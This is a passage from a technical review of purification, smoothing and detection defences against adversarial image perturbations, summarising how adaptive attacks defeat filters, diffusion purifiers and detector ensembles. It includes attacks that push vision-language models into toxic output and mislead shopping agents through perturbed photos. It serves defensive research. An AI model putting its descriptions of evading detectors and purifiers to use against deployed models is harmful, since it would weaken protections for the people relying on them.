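Adding noise and applying a learned denoiser can each correct a weakness in the other. Noise disrupts finely tuned perturbations, but an ordinary model performs poorly on the grainy image. A denoiser removes the grain, but because it was trained on random noise, it may let a faint, carefully shaped pattern through. If the defender adds strong noise first, the perturbation becomes a small part of a much larger disturbance, and the denoiser has to rebuild the fine detail. It does so based on what natural images usually contain, which need not include the attacker's pattern.

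In Belousov and colleagues' tests, a diffusion denoiser gave real protection against the static SIA attack only when it used strong noise.

### Pixel deflection and wavelet denoising

Aaditya Prakash and colleagues published an early defence of this kind, pixel deflection, in 2018. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, so smooth areas change little. It makes fewer replacements in the regions that matter most to the classifier, then applies a wavelet denoiser to the whole image.

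A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and several layers of detail. In a natural image, a few large coefficients at the edges carry most of the detail, while noise spreads over many small ones. The denoiser therefore shrinks every detail coefficient $w$ towards zero by a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{w} = \mathrm{sgn}(w)\,\max(|w|-\tau,\,0).$$

With a threshold of 10, a coefficient of 4 disappears and one of 50 becomes 40.

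Prakash and colleagues tested pixel deflection against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. Within months, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini attacked the whole pipeline with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 0%. Pixel deflection leaves most pixels unchanged and the wavelet step makes only small corrections, so the rough approximation "output equals input" gives the attacker a usable gradient.

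### How diffusion purification works

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses much stronger noise and a diffusion model instead of wavelets. It begins by mixing the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon .$$

The diffusion model adds noise over 1,000 steps, during which $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops adding noise at step $t^* = 100$. With the usual schedule, the image then keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

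The model then works back to step 0. At each step $t$, a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current image, and the model subtracts a small part of it:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image survives that single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$, so the same photograph comes out slightly different each time. After 100 such steps, the classifier labels the result.

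$t^*$ must be large enough for the noise to remove the perturbation, but too much noise erases the object, and the model may generate a different one. DiffPure uses 150 steps for ImageNet, which adds noise of about 66 pixel levels. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes SSNI, which chooses the noise level separately for each image. It adds more noise to images that seem less natural, as measured by the length of the model's score, an estimate of the direction in which the image would become more typical of natural images.

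Noise with a standard deviation of 43 levels doesn't completely hide a perturbation of 8 levels. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, such a perturbation can have a total length of 1.74, about ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.17 in any one direction. A network that responded to that pattern could still detect it easily. The protection therefore depends on what the denoiser keeps, which an adaptive attacker can try to influence.

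### A guarantee from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack within a certain distance of the original image, including attacks not yet invented. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proved a guarantee for this kind of classifier in 2018, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the best possible one in 2019.

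Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label $A$, and $p_B$ the probability that it gives the second most common label $B$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input value. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by a distance of $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$.

The shift does most damage to $p_A$ if the images labelled $A$ lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The cloud then moves straight towards the wrong side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement with the same $p_A$ loses more. Along a single direction the noise follows an ordinary normal curve, so after the shift the probability of $A$ is at least

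$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the same argument, the probability of $B$ is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Label $A$ must still win as long as the lower limit for $A$ is above the upper limit for $B$. Solving for the length of the perturbation gives the certified radius:

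$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the probability of $A$ to 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, which is a tie.

The defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, which limits the radius. If 100 noisy copies all receive label $A$, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 93.3%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies all receive label $A$, the radius rises to about 1.9.

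### The order that a certificate requires

The proof makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, so the classifier can include any stages that come after the noise, such as a denoiser, JPEG compression or rounding, and the formula for $R$ stays the same. Hadi Salman and colleagues used this in 2020 to propose denoised smoothing, which puts a learned denoiser between the noise and an ordinary pretrained classifier.

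The denoiser is meant to raise $p_A$. If the classifier gives the right label to only 60% of the noisy copies, and all the others get the same wrong label, the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.13. If denoising raises this share to 90%, the radius becomes 0.64. The guarantee holds even if the denoiser is easy to fool, because the defence always adds fresh noise to the attacker's input before denoising it.

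A stage before the noise is different, because it can enlarge the perturbation. Suppose that a stage $h$ never enlarges a change by more than a factor $L$, called its Lipschitz constant:

$$\lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 .$$

The certificate covers changes of length $R$ in the output of $h$, so it covers changes of length $R/L$ in the original image. A learned denoiser with $L = 5$ would cut the radius from 0.64 to 0.13. A Gaussian blur has $L = 1$, apart from small effects at the border, and leaves the radius unchanged.

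A stage with $L$ below 1 does not automatically give a larger radius. Halving the contrast of every image, for example, has $L = 1/2$, which doubles $R/L$ for a given $R$. But it also makes the image half as strong relative to the noise, which has the same effect as doubling the noise, so $p_A$ falls, which reduces $R$.

Rounding has no finite $L$, because an arbitrarily small change can push a pixel across a threshold and make it jump a whole level. If the defender rounds before adding noise, the certificate still covers changes to the rounded image, but not small changes to the original photograph. JPEG compression before the noise causes the same problem. For the same reason, Zhang and Liang argue for adding noise before discretisation.

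Adding noise before applying a bilateral filter also meets the ordering requirement for a certificate. But the certificate applies to the majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and most pre-processing pipelines classify only one copy.

### What certificates have achieved

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a classifier trained on noisy images. Denoised smoothing reached about 41% at the same radius without retraining the classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser and reached 71%, again without retraining.

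Dividing DiffPure's first equation by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ gives the original image plus Gaussian noise. This is exactly the form of input the certificate requires, so diffusion models fit this role. Carlini and colleagues chose the diffusion step whose noise matched the $\sigma$ they wanted and used the model to remove all the noise in a single pass.

Later work improved on these results. DiffSmooth, a 2023 method that adds a second, weaker round of smoothing after purification, raised certified ImageNet accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 36% to 53%. In 2024, Huanran Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model as the classifier itself and certified over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5.

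These radii are small compared with the budgets in most attack experiments. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values, so changing each by the usual 4 levels gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 7. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 0.3 levels to every value. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) excludes certified defences from its attacks because their guarantees apply to small L2 perturbations and need thousands of samples per image. Certificates are the only results here that a stronger attack cannot overturn, but they don't show that a purifier withstands a budget of 8/255.

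### Diffusion purification under adaptive attack

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their attack only approximated the gradient through the purifier, because storing every intermediate result for 100 network passes would take too much memory. Robust accuracy was 46.84% and 45.83% in two later evaluations with better gradients.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients using checkpointing. The attack stores only the image and the noise at each step. It then works backwards through the steps, recomputing each one and multiplying the derivatives together by the chain rule. This roughly doubles the running time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

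They compared this attack with BPDA on 510 images. Both attacks averaged 20 random draws per step, and the defence classified each image by a vote over 50 purified copies. They tested two kinds of diffusion model and an energy-based model, which purifies an image in 1,500 small noisy steps towards images it scores as more natural.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, exact gradients |
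|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's continuous diffusion model | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion model | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

BPDA broke pixel deflection but does little against diffusion purification, probably because it treats the defence's output as equal to its input, and a diffusion model changes the image too much for that to be a good approximation. On 100 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255, an attack using exact gradients reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with diffusion purification to 22%, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

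Random purification also makes it harder to decide when an attack has succeeded, because counting an image as broken after a single unlucky purification can make the attack look stronger than it is. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du, Hill and Cai measured accuracies from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification per image, but from 55.00% to 58.33% with a vote over 50 purified copies. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, had reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du, Hill and Cai checked the saved DiffAttack images with the 50-copy vote, accuracy was 61.57%.

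Whether a single failed purification should count against the defence depends on the application. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If each purification has an independent 10% chance of failing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten fails. Kassis and colleagues found robustness below 17.19% in a test that allows repeated attempts. Some of those failures would also occur without an attack, since purification sometimes spoils clean images.

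Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote, which helps against ordinary norm-bounded attacks. They then designed perturbations that vary slowly across neighbouring pixels, which reduced accuracy to about 0% even with the vote. These perturbations resemble natural content, so the denoiser tends to preserve them, much as a blur does. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under the same attack, on 64 images. The attack limits perceptual difference instead of the L-infinity norm, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 41.76% at 8/255.

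Kassis and colleagues argue that diffusion purification fails when the attacker has accurate gradients, because the network that estimates the noise can itself be attacked. Purification is usually explained as pulling an attacked image back towards natural images, but the perturbation can steer each denoising step until the purifier produces an image that the classifier gets wrong.

### Compression and randomness

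In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from their clean versions, mostly because of its own random noise. The L2 distance between the attacked and clean images rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards.

To separate the effect of the noise from that of the denoiser, they fixed all the random numbers. The purifier then becomes an ordinary deterministic function. A clean image goes to some nearby point, and slightly different versions of that image end up close to the same point. On average, the distance from a central point shrank from 1.00 to 0.24 with fixed randomness, but grew to 3.28 when the noise varied. They define the compression rate for a small change $\eta$ as

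$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\lVert f_\xi(x_0+\eta) - f_\xi(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert\eta\rVert},$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image and $f_\xi$ is the purifier with random numbers $\xi$. A rate of 0.25 means that only a quarter of the change remains.

They also let the attacker know the random numbers. With 100 steps of noise, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD when the attacker did not know the random numbers, 59.3% under EOT, and 23.7% when the attacker knew them. They attribute most of the reported robustness to gradient masking by the noise. They argue that even EOT is a kind of transfer attack, because it optimises against an average over many draws while the test uses one. The correlation between EOT's perturbations and the best ones for a particular draw was only 0.17.

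The 23.7% figure, however, understates accuracy for a system that allows only one attempt. An adaptive attacker is usually assumed to know the defence but not its future random numbers, so fresh randomness can offer real protection to such a system. The figure is a better measure of what the denoiser contributes by itself.

The same experiment compared the full purifier with a version that runs only the denoising half, again with known randomness.

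| Steps | Noise and denoising: compression rate | Accuracy | Denoising only: compression rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.177 | 43.0% |

Accuracy is higher with stronger compression in both versions, and denoising without the initial noise does better at every setting. This doesn't contradict the case for combining them, because the initial noise can help only when the attacker can't predict it. In this comparison the attacker knows the noise in advance, so it is only a fixed pattern added to every image, and the attacker can allow for it.

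Liu and Wei find that compression mainly shrinks changes that lead away from natural images, while changes from one natural-looking image to another largely survive. This fits the success of slowly varying perturbations.

### A purifier in front of a model tuned on noise

A purifier doesn't have to remove all the noise if the model that receives its output can tolerate some. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) combines a purifier with a noise-tolerant model in a defence called DiffPure-VLM. A vision-language model (VLM) answers text prompts about images, and an attacker can perturb an image so that the model produces toxic text it would normally avoid.

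They found that 50 steps of DiffPure leave a residue in the image that looks much like Gaussian noise. They counted a residue as Gaussian-like if its distribution closely followed a normal curve and its kurtosis was between 3 and 6. Kurtosis describes how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. They also fine-tuned the VLM's image encoder on about 6,500 instructions, adding noise to 70% of the training images. About 2,000 of the instructions taught the model to respond safely.

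The table gives the share of responses that were toxic, so lower figures are better. The attack budget was 32/255.

| Model | Clean image | Noisy image | Attacked | Attacked, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, original | 34.8% | 44.1% | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| MiniGPT-4, tuned | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |
| InternVL2, tuned | 29.9% | 34.5% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA, tuned | 43.6% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 43.9% |

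For the original MiniGPT-4, purification makes an attacked image about as harmful as a noisy one. The tuned model handles noise almost as well as clean images, so the combination removes the effect of the attack. Purification alone lowers the toxic share by 13.9 points and tuning alone by 5.7. If these gains simply added up, the combination would leave a toxic share of 39.8%, but it leaves 13.6%.

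Results for LLaVA don't show the same interaction. Wang and colleagues also tested a version tuned for safety without added noise. Purification lowered its toxic share by 19.3 points, compared with 18.6 for the version tuned on noise. The noise-tuned version ended with a lower toxic share because its share was already lower before purification.

In all these tests, the attacker finished the perturbation before purification. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the purifier would perform against an attacker who optimises through it, especially since it uses only 50 steps of noise. In Liu and Wei's classifier tests with known randomness, accuracy at that noise level was 8.6%.

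### Purifiers on web pages and photographs of text

VLMs also control software agents that read web pages and act on them. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared purifiers with stages that need less computation, using an agent based on the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to choose one of five products on a simulated shop page. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64 levels, which was visible but left the product recognisable.

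The static attacks included perturbations designed to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The adaptive attack optimised through each defence for 60 steps. The accuracy figures come from 60 pages, so most have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, static | Accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
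| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 points | 68.3% | – |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 3.0 points | 36.7% | – |
| Noise, 16 levels | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Noise, 32 levels | 6.5 points | 48.3% | – |
| Diffusion purifier, one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

This is good evidence that adding noise and then denoising works better than adding noise alone. With the usual schedule, the purifier with one noise level adds about 92 levels of noise, which would make the page unreadable without denoising. Because it then denoises the image, it loses less clean accuracy than plain noise of 32 levels and is far more accurate under the static attacks.

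The purifiers' accuracies under adaptive attack are upper bounds, and their true accuracies may be lower. Each attack step averaged only two random draws. In a check on 20 pages, running the attack for 180 steps with an extra restart lowered the one-level purifier's accuracy from 95% to 80%, so 60 steps were not enough. The Divide-and-Conquer purifier's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95%.

Choosing the noise to suit the image did not help. The Divide-and-Conquer purifier adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest, but removing this feature changed its static accuracy only within the margin of error, to 84.2%. SSNI scored 56.7%, against 75.0% for a fixed noise level with the same loss of clean accuracy. Its noise level hardly changed when Lin and colleagues added slowly varying perturbations to the product photograph, presumably because such patterns look like ordinary picture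 content.

Resizing can do more damage than the purifier. Diffusion models usually work on images of 256×256 pixels, so existing pipelines shrink the input first. This can erase letters in an image, and no denoiser can restore them. On photographs containing text, shrinking before purification lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Cutting the full-size image into overlapping tiles and purifying each one lowered it by 4.0 points, though this version also took a vote over more copies.

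### Perturbations fixed in advance

Some artists and photographers make their pictures less useful to image generators by adding perturbations before publishing them. Studies that try to remove this protection often find that simple filters or purifiers work well. Removing it is easier than defending against an adaptive attacker, because the perturbation is already fixed when the filter or purifier is chosen.

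Let $A(t,\delta)$ be how well a model works on an image with perturbation $\delta$ after pipeline $t$. For any set of pipelines and perturbations,

$$\max_t \min_\delta A(t,\delta) \;\le\; \min_\delta \max_t A(t,\delta).$$

On the left, the defender chooses a pipeline and the attacker responds to it. On the right, the attacker chooses a perturbation and the defender then picks the pipeline that best removes it. Suppose there are two filters and two perturbations, and each perturbation completely defeats a different filter but leaves 80% accuracy with the other. Accuracy is then 0% if the attacker chooses last and 80% if the defender does.

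The owner of a published picture can't update the perturbation in copies that other people already have. Someone with a copy can try several pipelines, including ones developed after the owner made the perturbation, and keep the best result. Adding a stage also helps more in this situation, because the owner can't adapt the perturbation to it.

An attacker can anticipate some filters when designing a perturbation. On photographs of text with a budget of 8/255, Lin and colleagues found that JPEG at quality 20 left 66.9% accuracy when the attacker had prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 57.1%. The undefended model's accuracy was 22.8%, so JPEG kept much of its benefit even against the wider preparation. An attacker who knew the exact setting could use the whole budget to defeat it.

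## Running several filters in parallel and comparing the answers

Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing, which uses parallel filters to detect an attack instead of undoing it. It compares the model's prediction for an image with its predictions for the filtered copies. Mild filtering should hardly change the prediction for a clean photograph. If the prediction changes a lot, the filtering has probably destroyed a perturbation, and the defender rejects the image.

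### The squeezing score

Let $g(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. For each filter $t_i$, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after filtering (the L1 distance). It then takes the largest result:

$$s(x) = \max_i \,\lVert g(x) - g(t_i(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

The score ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for complete disagreement. If the prediction for a clean image changes from 90% dog and 10% cat to 80% dog and 20% cat, the score is 0.2. If the prediction for an attacked image changes from 95% ostrich and 5% dog to 10% ostrich and 90% dog, the score is 1.7. The defender uses only clean images to set the threshold, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it.

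Xu and colleagues take the largest distance because they expect rounding to respond to small changes in many pixels and the median filter to respond to large changes in a few. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported detection accuracy against C&W attacks of 98.80% on handwritten digits and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

The later, fuller evaluation covered up to eleven static attacks per dataset. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector caught. The joint detector for digits uses one-bit rounding and a 2×2 median filter. The other two joint detectors use five-bit rounding, a 2×2 median filter and non-local means.

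| Dataset | Best single filter | Joint detector | False alarms, joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% (rounding) | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.6% (median) | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 81.6% (median) | 85.9% | 8.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the two extra filters add less than a percentage point. The shared threshold is a likely reason. A median filter changes some clean predictions strongly, so on its own it needs a threshold of 1.13 to keep false alarms down, while five-bit rounding needs only 0.33. The joint detector uses 1.14 for every filter, so rounding has to change a prediction more than three times as much as it would alone to raise an alarm. Xu and colleagues expect separate thresholds to work better.

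The joint detector also missed many examples from the simplest attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 20.8% of successful FGSM examples and 55.0% of those from an iterated version of FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes than the filters can undo.

### An attacker who optimises against all the branches

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences make a strong one when the attacker knows about them. For each image they searched for the smallest perturbation that worked, with no fixed limit on its size. They compared defences by the average L2 length of these perturbations, so a higher average means a better defence. The attack succeeded on every image for every defence in this table.

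| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for digits, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Joint detector with both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gives almost no protection on its own, and a larger one can make the classifier easier to attack. With a 5×5 window on the digits, the attacker needed a perturbation of only 0.612, less than half of what was needed against the undefended classifier. This is probably because the filter erases much of a thin pen stroke.

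The joint detector is 23% harder to beat than rounding alone on the digits, but 36% easier on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result can't reflect the true strength of the two defences. An adversarial image gets past the joint detector only if its rounded copy receives nearly the same prediction as the unrounded image, so the same image also fools rounding alone unless the wrong label had only a narrow lead. Perturbations much shorter than 0.945 must therefore be able to beat rounding, and the attack on it failed to find them.

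The way the attack worked makes this plausible. Rounding provides no gradient, so He et al. optimised against the bare classifier, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled it, and restarted many times from random positions. When attacking the joint detector, they also used the gradient of the median branch, which may have led to better solutions. BPDA, published the following year, would probably have found smaller perturbations in both cases.

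On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.601, spread evenly, changes each value by less than three colour levels. A higher detector score is meant to indicate an attack, but attacked images averaged 0.168 and clean images 0.225, so a stricter threshold would not help.

He et al. also attacked an ensemble of networks, each specialising in classes that networks often confuse under attack. On the digits, the attack needed a perturbation of length 2.50, 81% longer than for a single network, but it still made every relevant network agree on the wrong label.

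### Three unrelated detectors

Feature squeezing combines filters chosen to complement each other. Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors from separate research groups. Zhitao Gong's team had trained a network to tell attacked images from clean ones. Jan Hendrik Metzen's team did the same using the classifier's inner layers, and Reuben Feinman's team measured how unusual the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer was. The combined system rejects an image if any of the three detectors flags it.

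To attack it, He and colleagues turned the classifier $F$, which has $N$ classes, and the detectors into one network $G$ with an extra class for "adversarial":

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x)+1)\,\max_j F(x)_j .$$

$D(x)$ is the highest detector output and is positive when a detector raises an alarm. The factor is then above 1, so the extra class scores higher than all the others. An ordinary attack aimed at any other wrong class therefore has to fool the classifier without triggering any of the three detectors. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still less than one colour level per value.

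He and colleagues suggest that the detectors add little to each other because adversarial examples transfer between them. They built examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two:

| Built against | Fools Gong's | Fools Metzen's | Fools Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

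Adversarial examples that fool Gong's or Metzen's detector almost always fool Feinman's too, so adding Feinman's should contribute little. Only about half of the examples transfer between Gong's and Metzen's detectors, so transfer is only part of the explanation. The attack on the joint system doesn't depend on transfer, because it optimises against all three detectors at once.

### The reply from Xu and colleagues

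Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their later detector for digits, whose threshold was 0.0029, compared with 0.3076 for the detector that He and colleagues attacked. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 24% when it had to produce the least likely label. Many of the resulting images were hard to recognise. After Xu and colleagues limited every pixel change to 0.3, the success rate was 1% or lower.

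This probably overstates the detector's strength. The attack searched without limiting how much each pixel could change, and cutting its result back afterwards can easily spoil it. An attacker who stays within 0.3 throughout the search, as PGD does, might succeed far more often. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks with stronger settings get past the joint detector with little visible distortion.

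Xu and colleagues also varied the black-and-white cutoff at random, which lowered the 68% success rate to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs raised it to 46.5%.

### How false alarms add up

A system that rejects an image when any detector raises an alarm collects the false alarms of all its detectors. If $k$ detectors each flag a share $a$ of clean images, independently of each other, together they flag

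$$1-(1-a)^k .$$

If three detectors each flag 5% of clean images independently, at least one of them flags 14.3% of clean images, and with ten detectors this rises to 40%. For three detectors, the total would be 5% if they always flagged the same images and 15% if they never did. Filters in front of the same classifier probably cause some of the same images to be flagged, because they all tend to change the prediction for images the classifier was already unsure about.

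If three independent detectors together may flag only 5% of clean images, each may flag only about 1.7%. Thresholds strict enough to achieve this let more attacks through. When Xu and colleagues lowered the joint detector's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, to compare it with MagNet, its detection rate dropped from 84.5% to 61.9%.

The same formula describes the benefit of combining detectors against a static attacker. Three independent detectors that each catch half of all attacks catch 87.5% together. But an adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that all three miss, so their failures are no longer independent. The defender can then lose most of the extra detection while still getting all the extra false alarms.

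Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 85% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean images. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 85 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 14.3%, that share drops to about 0.6%.

A threshold that works on clean test images may also fail on ordinary images from elsewhere. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) applies a median filter to the inputs of deepfake detectors (which distinguish generated pictures from real ones) and measures how their outputs change. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

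For one detector, the score separated attacks aimed at that detector from clean fakes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC fell to 0.834 when the unattacked images were real photographs saved as JPEG at quality 80. For attacks aimed at a different detector, it was 0.225, so a harmless compressed photograph usually had a more suspicious score than an attacked image. Across the two-detector ensemble, the AUROC was 0.530. The study gives these results as a reason to combine filters that respond differently to JPEG compression and to attacks.

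### Filters on small devices

Cameras and phones often use networks built from depthwise-separable convolutions, which save computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) compared two such networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, with an ordinary ResNet50. They used FGSM with a static attacker on 500 images that all three networks classify correctly.

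At the smallest budget, the best defence for each model restored the correct label for 52.2% of images on ResNet50, 26.0% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. On MobileNetV2, the best defence was a Gaussian blur followed by JPEG, but five-bit rounding alone reached 25.6%. On ResNet50, four-bit rounding alone was best, and the same blur and JPEG pair reached only 31.2%.

On EfficientNetB0, all 14 filter settings also reduced clean accuracy, by between 8.2 and 44.8 points. The average drop calculated from the individual results is 23.1 points, although the paper's text gives 24.1. Mukta and colleagues conclude that filters disturb clean predictions more than adversarial ones, and propose using this difference to detect attacks.

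However, this difference is the opposite of what their detector needs. Like feature squeezing, the detector rejects images whose prediction changes a lot after filtering. If clean predictions change and adversarial ones don't, it will reject clean images and accept attacked ones. Reversing the rule would not help, because at least 55% of clean images kept their correct label under every filter and would then look suspicious.

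Mukta and colleagues counted only how often filtering restored the correct label, so it is also unclear whether adversarial predictions stayed the same. A prediction that changed from one wrong label to another would count as no recovery but could still produce a high squeezing score. They did not measure these scores or test a threshold.

The EfficientNetB0 results may come from an error in the attack. The reported image quality implies a root-mean-square difference of about 151 of the 255 colour levels between clean and attacked images, whatever the budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling of its inputs. But the attack may have used the wrong scale and wiped out most of the picture, which would also explain why it succeeded on nearly every image at every budget and why no filter could restore the label.

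Xu and colleagues had already tested such filters on a depthwise-separable network, MobileNet, in their ImageNet experiments, although Mukta and colleagues say nobody had. On MobileNet, a 3×3 median filter raised accuracy from 1% to 33% under FGSM, and from 3% to 79% under one version of the C&W attack. A filter that fails under FGSM may therefore still work against a more sophisticated attack, contrary to what Mukta and colleagues assume. When the attacker is static, C&W perturbations can be easier to remove than FGSM ones because they are smaller.

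### Many different members

Larger ensembles choose a label by a vote among their members instead of rejecting the image. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue that the members can be weak if there are many of them and they differ enough. Each member is a separate network trained on images altered by one transformation, such as rotation, compression, denoising or added noise. *ATHENA* uses 72 transformations for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

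Results under static attacks support the argument. On CIFAR-100, under an L0 attack called JSMA, a randomly chosen member got 52.3% of attacked images wrong, while averaging all 22 members reduced this to 34.6%. An adversarially trained network got 50.4% wrong. Ensembles with varied transformations usually did better than those that used only rotations or only shifts.

Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows every member of the CIFAR-100 ensemble. The attack picks one member, adds an FGSM perturbation against it, checks which members it has fooled, and repeats with another member until it has fooled enough of them or reached its limit. With perturbations of up to 5% of the image's L2 norm, only 7.4% of attacked images fooled the majority vote. At 27.5%, the share was 71.8%, and successful images fooled an average of 18 of the 22 members. These stronger examples took 34 seconds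 each to generate, 170 times as long as a static attack.

For a typical CIFAR-100 image, 5% corresponds to an L2 norm of roughly 1.5, close to the maximum under a budget of 8/255. The attack builds its perturbation from single FGSM steps against one member at a time and never optimises against the ensemble's combined output, as PGD could, so the 7.4% is less impressive than it would be against a stronger attack.

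### What extra members contribute

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined the same 72 transformations on handwritten digits. They separated 14 reversible ones, such as flips, shifts and quarter turns, from 58 irreversible ones, such as blur, compression and noise. A reversible transformation removes none of the perturbation, so an ensemble of them tests how much voting alone contributes.

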